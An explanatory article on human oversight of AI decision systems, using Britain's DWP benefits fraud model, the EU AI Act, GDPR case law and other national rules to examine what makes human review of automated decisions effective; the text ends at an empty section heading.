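# Human oversight of AI systems, and how researchers and policymakers can make it work

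## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor the system and can intervene, in order to reduce the harm it may do. Hospitals, employers, banks and government offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a diagnosis, a job, a loan or a payment, and many laws now require that people be able to monitor and overrule these systems. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying the same underlying problem in how people supervise automatic machinery in cockpits and nuclear plants. There is much less agreement about what oversight of AI involves in practice, and an ordinary case from a benefits office illustrates most of the difficulties.

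### A benefits office and its model

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid about 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a computer model to score requests for risk of fraud before paying them. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 entry in a public register of government algorithms, each high-scoring request goes to an employee, who reads the available information and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that a model sent the case, and DWP mixes in a control group of other requests. Foxglove, a campaign group that spent three years pressing for details, describes the same arrangement in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* and concedes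 that it could not prove that the algorithm decides any claim.

Developers built the model with machine learning. With hand-written rules, an official specifies in advance which requests to refer as suspicious, such as any from an address that appears on five other claims. With machine learning, developers give a computer many past cases whose outcomes they know, and the computer adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. According to the legal magazine Counsel, DWP trained its model on past fraudulent claims. The system flags any applicant whose score passes a threshold. Nobody wrote the resulting criteria, so nobody can check them just by reading them. The model may also reproduce patterns in the old cases, including those that reflect whom investigators suspected in the past.

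### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight often distinguish between a *human in the loop* and a *human on the loop*. A human in the loop makes or approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop, such as an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, watches a system act by itself and can step in.

Writers use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that "human in the loop" can refer to a worker who labels training examples for a model or to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose replacing the loop metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. The person's involvement is *constitutive* if it would not, and *corrective* if it would but the person could have prevented or changed the result.

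Older classifications of automation understate the difference between requiring a human's approval and giving a human the chance to veto. Engineers have long ranked automation by how much authority the machine has. On one influential scale, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves, while a level-six computer carries it out unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. If the supervisor falls asleep, the level-five computer carries out none of its suggestions and the level-six computer carries out all of them.

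The answer to the causal question depends on the decision, as the DWP system shows. When the model flags a request, the caseworker is a gate, because the department cannot refuse the advance unless that person decides to. When no fraud control stops a request, DWP pays it automatically, typically on the same day. The department's assurance that there is "always a human intervention and decision" therefore holds only for flagged requests. In *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Western (2025) confirms that DWP automates some decisions elsewhere and tells the people affected how to ask for a human review. This corrective arrangement is rather weak, since it relies on the claimant to challenge the decision.

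People can also correct a system at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish intervening while a decision is being made from reviewing logs afterward and changing how the system will behave in future. A third option is to set limits in advance and revise them based on results. For example, a self-driving car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a person can adjust how readily the car brakes.

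Neither position in the causal chain is enough to make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux use the term only for a person who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, is systematically prepared to do so, and aims to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. The DWP caseworker judges the claim independently, but can hardly monitor a model without knowing that it had a part in the case. Hiding the score is a sensible way to stop staff from deferring to it, but it means that other people have to oversee the model.

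Baum and Laux are recommending a usage and say that they are not interpreting any statute. Their definition leads them to claim that oversight is always a corrective role, even when the overseer is also the gate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers that grew out of a 2025 seminar, uses a looser definition and puts less weight on causal position. It requires that an organisation assign the task deliberately, that one or more people monitor and intervene, and that the result be judged by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes can be both user and overseer. Baum and Laux also allow one person to hold both roles, but they worry about it because someone who runs a process tends to lose the distance needed to criticise it. Often different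 people hold the two roles. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the operator of a system may be only a user, with someone else responsible for backing them up.

### Single outputs, patterns and outside checks

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* means watching individual outputs and overriding a bad one before it does damage, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. *Systemic oversight* means watching the system's behaviour over many cases and redesigning or retraining it when something is wrong. *Compliance oversight* means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. Regulators and auditors do similar work from outside the hospital.

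The layers are not interchangeable, because front-line staff cannot see some faults. A caseworker reviewing one request from a sixty-year-old cannot tell that the model flags people of that age too often, but a year of statistics can reveal the pattern. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared age groups with claimants aged 35 to 44. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag those aged 55 to 65, but staff who reviewed the flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse them, so its flags were less often correct for older people. The model was also 2.27 times as likely to flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate.

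The nationality figure is weaker evidence of a fault than the age figure, because a model that tracked a real difference in risk could also produce equal refusal rates. DWP still treated both figures as reasons to retrain the model, and kept it running in the meantime.

Systemic oversight can only detect problems that show up in recorded data. DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions to reach the 70% response rate it wants. Amnesty International argued in a submission to Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

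Outside bodies have also looked at the model. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, warned that machine learning carries an inherent risk of bias. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP was by then running weekly fairness checks because of some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited the department, saw confidential material and satisfied itself that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026.

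That finding is more reassuring about the model's inputs than about its effects. A model with no record of nationality can still flag foreign nationals more than twice as often if other facts about a claim correlate with being foreign. The watchdog had discussed DWP's fairness assessment with the department and judged the safeguards sufficient. Part of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement.

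### Why require oversight at all?

The first reason people usually give for human oversight is that a human will catch errors, especially when a case has a feature the model has no data about. Another is respect for the person affected. Someone whose rent depends on a decision should have a human consider their case. A third is responsibility, since a person, unlike a model, can be held to account. *Humans in the Loop*, a study by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), gives a longer list of roles for the human, which includes slowing a process down, preserving a job, and serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risk.

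These purposes are easy to confuse, and a design that serves one may work against another. Hiding the score from caseworkers, for example, protects their independence, which should help accuracy. But a claimant who wants to know why the department delayed her request will get no answer, because the caseworker, the only person she deals with, does not know either. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people cannot exercise their rights unless they know when automated tools play a part in decisions about them.

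Before DWP had the model, it made all Universal Credit claimants travel to a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Requiring everyone to meet a person was not obviously more respectful than paying them the same day with no questions asked.

An AI system may also cause harm before anyone makes the final decision. DWP is testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department has promised staff will always decide the outcome. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the trial, says that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error. If that is right, most reviews take up claimants' time and worry them without finding an error, and a careful human decision at the end does not undo that.

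Similarly, a person can be responsible for a decision without being able to catch the system's errors. The caseworker can answer for a refusal, and the claimant can appeal it, but the caseworker has no control over whom the model flags. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A summary of *Humans in the Loop* uses the phrase "liability sponge" for a human whose function is to take blame that would otherwise reach the system's makers. Such an arrangement fully meets the demand for a responsible person but may not prevent any errors. A team of statisticians who correct the model twice a year might prevent many errors without ever speaking to a claimant. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should decide what they want the human for, and then regulate the human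 and the machine as one system.

### A legal word and a factual question

A legislature can require oversight to be effective, but whether a given arrangement is effective is a factual question that is hard to answer from outside. Baum and Laux observe that an overseer who watches attentively and rightly leaves the system alone makes no difference to its outputs. An inattentive overseer makes no difference to them either. The two differ in what would have happened if the system had gone wrong. Finding that out requires planting errors, sampling cases that nobody flagged, or measuring harm with and without the overseer.

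DWP has done some of this by sending staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. But it counts a flag as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the advance, so it measures the model against caseworkers' judgement, and its published figures include no separate test of that judgement. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals. He added that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are actually fraudulent.

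Even the figure of 2.9 takes some statistics to interpret. DWP describes its comparison sample as random low-risk and random high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If this means half and half, and staff find fraud in a share *h* of the high-risk requests and a share *l* of the low-risk ones, the rate in the sample is (*h* + *l*)/2. That is at least *h*/2, so, chance variation aside, the model could not look more than twice as good as the sample. Either the department weighted the results or it meant something else by "equal proportions". The explanation is probably innocent, but a minister or judge who read only the headline figure would not know to ask for it. A law that demands effective oversight therefore depends on governments finding people who can ask such questions and understand the answers.

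## What do laws require of the people who oversee AI?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes in unusual detail what an overseer must be able to do. Its oversight duties apply to *high-risk systems*. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. Others are used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act divides the oversight duties between the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

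An employer cannot avoid these duties by having a manager approve every ranking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reasoned in draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement does not change a system's purpose or the area in which it is used. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that human oversight is therefore a condition of complying with the high-risk rules and does not affect whether they apply.

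Article 6(3) of the AI Act also exempts a system for an Annex III use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. One example is a system that detects deviations in decisions people have already made, as long as it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider decides for itself whether a system qualifies. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a system meant only to support a human decision can still steer it. If the provider concludes that the system is not high-risk, the Act's safeguards against that influence do not apply.

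The exception does leave a gap, but the law limits it. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exception also does not cover any system that profiles individuals, which rules out most software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the official text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

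An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The provider has much of the information needed to do this. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the technical documentation that the Act requires, which must include the system's expected accuracy, its accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. An overseer who has these accuracy figures can compare them with the system's actual performance.

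The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Psychologists usually also include the tendency to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which the Act's description leaves out. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find it strange that the Act names no other. For example, people sometimes distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate than a human, and nobody knows how this aversion interacts with automation bias. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments on over-reliance and called for training and safety by design to overcome it, but the final Act kept the term without the explanation.

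The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". That wording suggests that a provider need not invent a way to explain a model if none yet exists. But even simple numbers can be hard to interpret. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system sets a fairness threshold requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the men's, which fails the test. If the system had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 100%.

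With so few applicants, the failed test is very weak evidence that anything is wrong. Passing it would not prove that the selection was fair either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer who has to protect applicants' fundamental rights must apply EU non-discrimination law, whatever threshold the provider has chosen. Courts have so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics when they apply that law. An employer could therefore look at the 75% and reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

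Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 contains no rule about when they should do so. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's exclusive focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as humans keep decision-making power. They worry that a provider could respond by designing its system to encourage too many overrides. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and people such as a qualified applicant whom the software recommended but a suspicious manager rejected.

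Finally, someone must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", through a stop button or something similar. A safe state is harder to define for DWP's model for benefit advances than for a robot arm. If the department switched the model off, it could pay every advance unchecked, which would let more fraud through, or hold every request until an employee had read it, which would leave people without money for rent. The department would need to choose between these options before an emergency.

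The person who decides individual cases need not have all five abilities. Britain's DWP, for example, hides its model from caseworkers. Britain is outside the EU, but if a department in an EU country did the same with a high-risk system, it would have to give the monitoring to other staff.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The five abilities, by contrast, are compatible with a system that acts by itself while someone watches. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these areas, so the rule's value depends heavily on how governments use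 the exception.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, but the overseer usually works for the deployer. Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. Read together with Article 14, the four requirements cover different ways an overseer can fail. Someone trained on the software may still lack the competence to judge whether a diagnosis is plausible. An employee who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation has little authority, even with an override button. Support presumably includes enough time and access to information, since even an expert with full authority can do little to check two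 hundred cases an hour. However, the Act sets no minimum time per case, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

Other parts of Article 26 are more concrete. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use.

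That last duty would meet the Public Law Project's objection to secrecy at DWP, but claimants would not learn from it alone who oversees the tool or how well they do it.

Companies can easily assume that naming an overseer is enough to comply with the law. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists oversight records among the common gaps and says that teams often point to an organisational chart as if it were enough. A chart can show whom a company has assigned, but not whether that person understands the system or has ever felt able to overrule it.

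### What falls between provider and deployer

Like product safety law, the Act places most duties on whoever makes the product. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the causes of automation bias do not all lie with the provider. The provider controls the interface, the way it presents recommendations, and the instructions. The deployer largely controls workload, training, the working environment and accountability for decisions. Tiredness and conscientiousness vary between overseers, although an employer can influence tiredness by setting reasonable hours.

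Suppose a radiologist accepts a wrong AI diagnosis at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The AI's provider can say that its manual warned about over-reliance. The hospital can say that it assigned a trained specialist, as Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires, and that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias appears only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers. Both arguments have some support in the Act, and a persuasive interface and the radiologist's exhaustion may have caused the mistake together.

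Laux and Ruschemeier think courts can close part of this gap by reading the two articles together. If the legislature considered automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) should include whatever the deployer can do to make staff aware of it. They call this interpretation plausible, and it fits the purpose of the Act. But no court has to accept it, and Article 26 would have been clearer if it had mentioned the bias.

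They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as merely a requirement to put a notice in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never assesses whether its warning works cannot know whether it is. They think the Act should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias. But the provision mentions only awareness, and some of the most useful measures, such as giving an overseer fewer cases, may reduce mistakes without making anyone more aware.

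Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but an authority would first have to prove the breach. It can rarely prove from one bad decision that automation bias was the cause, since the overseer may have considered the case carefully and still got it wrong. Researchers usually establish the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a workplace in this way would cost too much for most legal cases, and that courts would rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could check what overseers had been told about the bias, or use the time stamps in the logs to see whether they approved cases so quickly, for example within three seconds each, that they were unlikely to have read them.

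Technical standards could make the duty more specific. If providers follow a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that they comply with the requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that such standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best method, but they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper, but it could become the kind of formality that Laux and Ruschemeier want to avoid.

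### The 2026 delay

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, now requires Annex III systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems in regulated products to comply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

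A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early. It also means that two employers could buy similar hiring software in 2028, but the law would have required only one of the makers to design its product for oversight.

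The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including Article 14, for products that other EU safety laws cover. It may do this only where those laws give at least equivalent protection, and it must specify the products and conditions by August 2027. For most machinery, the EU will write the AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

Another change concerns *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI systems sensibly. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version requires them to take measures to "support the development" of literacy and specifies that they don't have to guarantee a particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change by citing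 the burden on companies, especially smaller ones.

The softer wording does not change Article 26(2), which will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training. But Article 26(2) does not apply to hiring and credit systems until December 2027. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main requirement on the skills of people who use these systems.

Official guidance on oversight has also been slow. The draft guidelines of May 2026 were due in February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that they cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already written its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. It may help companies in Spain,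 but it cannot settle what the article means across the EU.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The EU had a rule about automated decisions before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

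Involving a human can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system under the AI Act remains high-risk however many people check its outputs. The GDPR rule gives companies an incentive to put someone in the process, and courts must decide whether that person's role is real. In Baum and Laux's terms, lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a constitutive human, whereas the oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act is corrective.

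In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on when a credit score counts as an automated decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that borrowers would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain a score that someone else had calculated.

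Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR. For example, a bank might train its loan officers, give them authority to overrule scores and warn them about automation bias. If the officers routinely follow the score anyway, the bank's decisions may still count as solely automated, despite the officers' formal powers.

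The Court's test leaves open how to treat loan officers who agree with a score 97% of the time. They may be accepting it without checking, or they may be checking it properly and finding that it is usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know what the officers looked at and what they did when the score was wrong. DWP's practice of hiding the score from caseworkers would be useful evidence here.

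In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them, and Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted that explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not established what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers also had no opportunity to discuss the accusations with a person before losing their accounts.

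The Dutch judges thus looked for several of the qualities that Article 26(2) of the AI Act now lists, although the law they were applying does not mention those qualities. Their approach also puts useful pressure on companies to show how they reviewed a decision. A driver cannot find out how an internal team reached its decision, but the company can produce its training records and logs. If it cannot, a court has good reason to doubt that the review was meaningful.

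The two EU laws also allocate responsibility differently. The GDPR's main duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed, which will usually be the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's oversight duties under the AI Act do not normally make it a joint controller, because a company that only supplies a system has no influence over the particular data its customers process. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a data protection claim against the employer, while the authorities that enforce the AI Act are responsible for dealing with the design that misled the employer's staff.

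### Rules in the United States and elsewhere

Other laws use both approaches. Some regulate the quality of a human's involvement directly, and others use it to determine whether further duties apply.

| Rule | Who is covered | What the human must do | Start | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law that make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 | The rules do not apply where a human is involved in this way |
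| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Organisations that use automated systems in consequential decisions about people | Review an adverse decision | A court order holds back enforcement | Review is due only as far as it is "commercially reasonable" |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms that organise work such as driving and delivery | Monitor automated systems, override their decisions, and personally take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account | Member states must adopt national rules by 2 December 2026 | It covers only platform work |
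| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people using personal data | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | February 2026 | Without such involvement, most decisions are still lawful if the organisation provides safeguards |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of "high-impact" AI | Manage and supervise the system | 22 January 2026 | The government has promised at least a year without fines |

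California's definition of human involvement is more specific than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it has a similar effect. The rules don't apply to a lender whose employee reads each automated recommendation, weighs the other evidence and can change the result. If the employee just clicks "approve", the lender must give applicants notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Unlike Article 14, the regulations contain a fairly concrete test of what the reviewer does in an individual case, but they contain much less about whether the software's design makes that possible.

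California has also considered separate rules for employers. In 2025 its governor vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 947.

Colorado's qualification could matter a great deal. Human review is most expensive, relative to what the company has at stake, when a system makes many low-value decisions, which are also the ones organisations are most inclined to automate. A company could argue that having staff reconsider thousands of rejected rental applications would not be commercially reasonable. The argument's success would depend on how courts interpret "commercially reasonable", and they will have little opportunity to do so while enforcement is on hold.

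The Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act. It reserves certain decisions for a human, so a delivery company may not let software close a courier's account and have a person review the decision only if the courier complains. It also protects overseers from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job, including when they override the system. Overseers with formal authority may hesitate to use it if each override slows down the business, and the AI Act addresses that problem much more vaguely, by referring to "necessary support".

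In Britain, the 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act also relaxed the older restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The definition makes token human review easier to identify, but organisations found to rely on it now face fewer restrictions than before.

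The US military uses a more flexible standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every shot. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where a defensive system operates and which kinds of target it may engage, then let it respond to incoming missiles too quickly for anyone to intervene. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so two officers can disagree about whether a person must be watching.

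## What does a person need in order to oversee an AI system effectively?

The AI Act requires human oversight to be effective but does not define the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that they hoped courts and standards bodies could use. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, so they consider an overseer effective only if the person can reliably prevent harm. To do that, the person must have an available action that would prevent the harm (*causal power*), know when and how to take it (*epistemic access*), be able to carry it out (*self-control*), and want to do so (*fitting intentions*).

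### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Overseers have causal power if they can change what the system does or what happens as a result. How much they need depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking and report the problem to the provider. An overseer without causal power can see harm happening but cannot prevent it. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to raise objections that managers routinely ignore. An unattractive option still gives the overseer causal power. A worker with a working stop button can halt a production line, even if there are very good reasons not to.

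Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. Without it, an overseer may have a working override button but not know which outputs to override. Partial knowledge can be enough. A doctor can reject a diagnosis without understanding how the software calculated it, if the patient's scan plainly contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers may also need to understand a system's inputs, an ability that Article 14 of the AI Act does not list. For example, if admissions software misreads a foreign transcript as a set of missing grades, an officer who sees only the applicant's low ranking cannot notice the error.

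A person with both power and knowledge can still fail to act if they lack self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take it away, and so can the job itself. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight will fail even if the employee is conscientious. Someone who slams a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, still counts as having self-control, because it doesn't require slow deliberation.

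Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce risks and give proper weight to the interests of the people affected. In an extreme case, a racist overseeing university admissions might override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. More commonly, an overseer has two conflicting roles. A human resources manager, for example, may have to choose the best candidates and also make sure that the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview applicants who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to neglect fairness. The AI Act contains almost nothing about intentions because it regulates what people do, but the threat of large fines gives companies some reason to care about their overseers' intentions.

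The first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are also the usual philosophical requirements for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, a "liability sponge" who lacks any of the three doesn't deserve the blame. Courts may still hold that person liable, because legal definitions of responsibility differ from this one.

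Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness comes in degrees. They do not specify how much of each condition is enough, arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. This is reasonable for a general definition, but it limits how a regulator can use the list. An inspector can conclude that oversight will fail if a condition is missing, but learns much less from finding all four present to some extent.

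A measure that supports one of these conditions can also undermine another. Employees who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, which improves their epistemic access. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, their intention to intervene may weaken, and they may let a bad output stand because they cannot explain what is wrong with it.

### Checking an AI's reading of a head scan

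A 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides what an overseer does with these capacities into four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The overseer then watches the result, so the steps form a loop. In one of their examples, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability of bleeding, and can move urgent cases up the list of scans to read.

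The radiologist *monitors* the tool by comparing its output with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. Knowing the tool's typical mistakes helps, because calcium deposits, recent surgery or patient movement can cause errors. If the radiologist disagrees with the output, they *assess the risk*. A missed bleed may delay surgery, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. The radiologist then *decides* whether to accept the output, override it or ask a colleague for a second opinion, and *intervenes*, for example by correcting the report and alerting the neurosurgeons.

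Systemic oversight follows the same steps over longer periods. If a clinical safety officer notices that false alarms have become more common, for example, a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The officer partly depends on the radiologist, because if she corrects each mistake without reporting it, the officer may not notice a pattern.

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor an AI system successfully only if the relevant information is available, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. The information also has to be available in time. If the tool misses a bleed and leaves the scan far down the list, the radiologist may read it correctly an hour later, after the delay has harmed the patient. Overseers may miss information because the screen is badly designed or because frequent false alarms have led them to stop paying attention. They can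 also misinterpret a probability of 90% if the tool is badly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right.

To intervene, an overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. Being able to act requires permission, skill, an accurate understanding of the situation and the willingness to take responsibility. When several people share the job, they must also coordinate. A radiologist may have full authority to get a second opinion on every doubtful scan, but that authority is little use on a night shift when nobody else is available. Feasibility depends on how often the overseer has to intervene, how much effort it takes, what it costs and whether the intervention might itself cause harm.

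Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring exercise, writing down who did what revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercises suggest that the template is good at exposing gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

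### When review adds more errors than it removes

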